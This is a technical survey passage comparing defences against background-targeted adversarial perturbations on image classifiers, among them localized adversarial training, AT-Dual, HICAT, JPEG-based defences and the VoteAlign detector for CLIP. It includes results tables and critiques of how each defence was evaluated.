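Adversarial training needs no extra program at prediction time. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training pictures of [ max L(x + d, y) over all allowed d ]

Adversarial training alters each batch of pictures to make the current network mislabel them, then updates the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. Defences of this kind differ mainly in which perturbations they allow.

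Rothberg and colleagues' method, localized adversarial training, allows changes only in the background. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 0.3. The background attack left the middle of each picture unchanged. The table gives the average loss. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes would give a loss of 2.3.

| Network trained on | Clean pictures | Background attack | Whole-image attack |
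|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.21 | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| Whole-image attacks | 0.40 | 0.52 | 2.34 |
| Background attacks | 0.21 | 0.23 | 45.37 |

Training on background attacks almost eliminated their effect without increasing the loss on clean pictures. The paper doesn't give the defended networks' accuracy, but their loss implies a minimum. A mislabelled picture has a confidence of at most 0.5 in its correct class, and therefore a loss of at least 0.693. The average loss under the background attack was 0.23, so at most a third of the pictures were mislabelled and accuracy was at least 67 per cent, compared with 59.26 per cent for the undefended classifier.

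The protection did not extend to whole-image attacks on CIFAR-10, although the same training cut the loss from 68.19 to 0.55 on the simpler MNIST digits. The paper also reports a 1.63 per cent fall in loss on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but a difference this small between single networks could easily be chance.

It is unclear how well this defence works against an attacker who knows about it. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the attack for each trained network. The training algorithm, as written, also computes the noise for the whole image and then restricts it to the background, so the network may have trained on weaker attacks than it would face.

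### Training with two budgets

AT-Dual, the defence of Tong and colleagues, trains on their dual perturbations, with one budget for the foreground and a larger one for the background. The objective also includes the foreground score S:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(x + d, y) + λ · S(x + d) ], subject to ‖F ⊙ d‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖B ⊙ d‖ ≤ ε_B

S does not depend on the classifier's weights, so it affects only which perturbations the network sees during training. In the main experiment, λ was zero during training, and AT-Dual was simply adversarial training with Euclidean budgets of 2 and 20. AT-Dual uses masks only in training because Tong and colleagues wanted to leave no segmentation step for an attacker to exploit later.

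Under a dual attack with the same budgets, the classifier trained with ordinary PGD was less than 10 per cent accurate. AT-Dual improved on this by up to 40 per cent, which must mean percentage points, since a relative gain of 40 per cent would be less than 4 points. AT-Dual was also about 20 per cent more accurate under whole-image PGD attacks with a norm above 3. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as relatively small but shows it only in graphs.

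The attacks used the trained network's own gradients and ran for 100 steps, twice as many as in training, so this is a fair test against an informed attacker. The comparison between the two defences is less fair, because AT-Dual trained on perturbations with a total norm of up to 20.1 and the other network on perturbations with a norm of 2. Training a network with a norm of 20 on the whole picture would show whether the split between foreground and background helps, or just the larger perturbations.

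Gradient maps suggest that AT-Dual changes how the network uses the background. The AT-Dual network's maps had sharper object edges and less background noise than the PGD-trained network's. But Tong and colleagues present this result as exploratory, and the attacks in their main tests also changed the foreground.

### Estimating whether the background helps

Luo and colleagues proposed HICAT in 2026 to reduce harmful reliance on the background without discarding useful context. It builds on training with inverse adversarial examples, which are pictures perturbed to make the network more confident in the correct class. The network learns to give attacked pictures scores similar to those it gives the inverse examples. Luo and colleagues found that the inverse perturbations shift the network's attention towards the background, so some of the added confidence comes from there rather than from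 the object.

HICAT therefore estimates a background bias for each picture. It replaces the object with noise to get a background-only version x′, and uses a separate network to compare the confidence in the correct class:

Δ = p(y | x) − p(y | x′)

b = Δ / (|Δ| + ξ)

This is a shorter form of the paper's formula, and ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. A second small network learns to predict b from the picture alone. Its prediction, g, determines how much of the background's contribution to subtract from the scores of the inverse example:

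corrected scores = scores − ((1 − g) / 2) · background-only scores

If g is 1, nothing is subtracted, because the background counts as helpful or neutral. If g is −1, the background-only scores are subtracted in full. Another loss term discourages scores that point in the same direction as the background's.

The bias formula is crude because, when ξ is very small, b is close to 1 or −1 whatever the size of the difference. Suppose that removing a dog from a carpet lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.01, and removing a snowplough from a snowy road lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60. Both pictures get a b of about 1, although only the second background is very informative about the object.

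Even so, HICAT did better than the methods it was compared with. DHAT, the group's earlier method, always subtracts the full background scores, and UIAT uses inverse examples without correction. All the networks in the table are WideResNets. The budget was 8 levels for CIFAR and 4 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
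|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94% | 52.17% | 57.65% | 29.03% | 62.64% | 40.18% |
| DHAT | 83.95% | 53.10% | 59.14% | 30.17% | 65.90% | 41.70% |
| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 62.38% | 31.24% | 67.12% | 42.85% |

HICAT beats DHAT by 1.1 to 1.5 points under attack and by 1.2 to 3.2 points on clean pictures. The estimator seems to help, since fixing the estimate at zero for every CIFAR-10 picture lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.56 to 52.99 per cent. HICAT normally uses a heat map to outline objects in training. Replacing it with the segmentation network SAM gave better masks and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.56 to 56.10 per cent.

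AutoAttack targets the finished classifier, and HICAT has no separate component for an attacker to bypass at prediction time. But the attacks perturbed the whole image, so the results don't show whether HICAT protects the background in particular. This matters because adversarially trained networks tend to rely more on context than ordinary networks do.

### Compressing every picture

JPEG compression removes much of the fine noise from a plain background, so a defender can compress each picture before classifying it. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, using two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Stronger compression made the attacks less successful up to a point, after which errors increased, probably because compression also damaged the picture. DeepFool was easier to reverse, and on CIFAR-10 its success fell sharply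 even at quality 100. They suggest this may be due to the loss of colour detail.

To reduce the errors caused by compression itself, they retrained the classifier on images compressed at qualities from 100 down to 20. Each of the nine resulting networks started from the weights of the previous one, which saved time. An ensemble of these networks corrected the great majority of the wrong labels. A 2018 version from the same group also varied the compression quality at random from block to block.

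The attacks in the 2017 tests used the original classifier's gradients and ignored the compression. An informed attacker could include both the compression and all the networks by maximising the sum

Σₖ L(fₖ(JPEG(x + M ⊙ d)), y)

with a smooth approximation of the rounding, like Shin and Song's. Whole-image attacks that allow for compression have worked well against single networks. In the tests by Räber, Plesner and colleagues, this lowered ResNet-50's accuracy at quality 75 from 96 to 24 per cent.

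### Compressing the background more strongly

Prakash and colleagues designed a JPEG encoder that keeps more detail in the object than in the background. A network produces a heat map of the regions likely to contain objects, and the encoder rounds the DCT coefficients more coarsely elsewhere. Any JPEG decoder can open the resulting file.

In the earlier example of a plain wall, the left-right pattern had a coefficient of 14.5 and survived compression at quality 50. At quality 10, the table entry rises from 11 to 55, so the coefficient rounds to zero. The encoder could use quality 10 for the background and quality 75 for the object, where the entry is about 6. Detail of the same strength on the object would then be stored as 12, so the encoder could remove a coarse background perturbation without erasing similar detail from the object.

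The first version of the heat map combines the network's responses for all classes that seem to be present, so an attack that makes the network predict the wrong class also distorts the map. The encoder then preserves regions that support the wrong label. In the second version, Prakash and colleagues add small random changes to the picture and to the network's internal values, and average the resulting maps.

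They tested the encoders on 300 ImageNet pictures that had been altered to fool ResNet-50.

| Encoder | Correct labels recovered | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JPEG | 52% | 24.3 dB | 0.62 |
| Region-aware, first heat map | 65% | 24.6 dB | 0.64 |
| Region-aware, averaged heat map | 82% | 27.4 dB | 0.86 |

Plain JPEG used the quality setting that recovered the most labels. The first region-aware version recovered 13 points more at almost the same picture quality, which is good evidence that concentrating the compression outside the object helps. The second version recovered even more labels and distorted the pictures less.

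This defence seems well suited to background attacks, since it compresses most strongly where the attacker has made changes. But the tested attacks could alter any pixel, and none was computed to fool the encoder. The first heat map failed even against attacks not aimed at it, which is a bad sign. An attacker who knows the defence could try to make the background look salient, and could average over the random changes in the second version just as the defender does.

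### Detecting altered pictures

A detector flags suspicious pictures instead of repairing them. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, describe one for CLIP that is very accurate against faint attacks it has not been optimised to resist. CLIP's transformer processes a picture in 12 blocks, and the detector reads the class token after the 4th, 8th and 12th. Three small networks turn these values into scores, and the detector averages the scores after putting them on a common scale. A separate linear classifier checks the result. The detector flags a picture only if

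average score > τ and v > 0

where v is the linear classifier's output. Wan and Yang chose the threshold τ using 50,000 normal pictures, aiming for at most one false alarm per 1,000. They trained the detector on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked pictures.

The table compares it with two other recent detectors. The attacks could change each value by at most 3 levels, and the percentages cover only pictures that fooled CLIP. APGD-DLR is a version of PGD with a different loss.

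| Detector | False alarms in 100,000 normal pictures | PGD detected | APGD-DLR detected | AutoAttack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 99 | 76.55% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

VoteAlign missed one of the 3,066 successful PGD attacks. Its low rate of false alarms matters because attacks are presumably rare. If a website receives a million pictures and 100 of them are attacks, VoteAlign would flag about 270 normal pictures along with the 100 attacks. At TTP's false alarm rate, it would flag about 890 normal pictures.

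Wan and Yang optimised the attacks only to fool CLIP, then ran the detector on the finished pictures. Relying on such tests is risky. Changing the loss was enough to make CSR and TTP miss far more attacks, even though the attack with the new loss, APGD-DLR, does not target them either.

VoteAlign's use of two conditions reduces false alarms but could help an informed attacker, who needs to avoid only one of them. For example, the attacker could maximise

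L(x + d, y) − c · max(0, v(x + d))

where c sets the importance of evading the linear check. All the parts are differentiable, so PGD can follow the gradient of this expression. Whether it would succeed within 3 levels is unknown, but the history of detectors is discouraging. Of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2017, they considered only one not completely broken, and even against that one they could make imperceptible changes to CIFAR pictures.

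### What the defences cost and which attacks they faced

Adversarial training requires much more computation during training, because ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient calculations for each update, but the finished classifier runs at its normal speed. HICAT's estimator adds little training time, with each round taking 0.176 GPU-hours compared with 0.171 for UIAT. The other defences mostly add computation for every image they process.

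| Defence | Main cost | Attacks tested | Background-only attack? | Attack aimed at the whole defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background removal (Vaishnavi and colleagues) | A mask for every picture, lost context | PGD on the object | No | No, masks assumed correct |
| Heat and Blur | Two classifications and a backward pass, some clean accuracy | Carlini–Wagner, L-BFGS, boundary attack | No | No |
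| Localized adversarial training | Longer training | PGD | Yes | Unclear |
| AT-Dual | Longer training, masks in training | PGD, dual perturbations, JSMA | No, foreground also changed | Yes |
| HICAT | Longer training, masks in training | PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack | No | Yes |
| JPEG ensemble (Das and colleagues) | Compression and up to nine networks | FGSM, DeepFool | No | No |
| Region-aware JPEG | Several heat maps for every picture | FGSM, iterated FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool and a one-step gradient attack | No | No |
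| VoteAlign | 2.6 milliseconds and a few false alarms | PGD, two APGD versions, AutoAttack | No | No |

Of these defences, only localized adversarial training has been tested directly against background-only changes, and that test used small networks and images no more than 32 pixels across. For classifiers of full-size photographs, AT-Dual is the closest option, but its background budget of 20 is meant for visible noise. To protect against faint changes, a defender would have to choose smaller budgets and measure the protection again by running masked PGD against the trained network.
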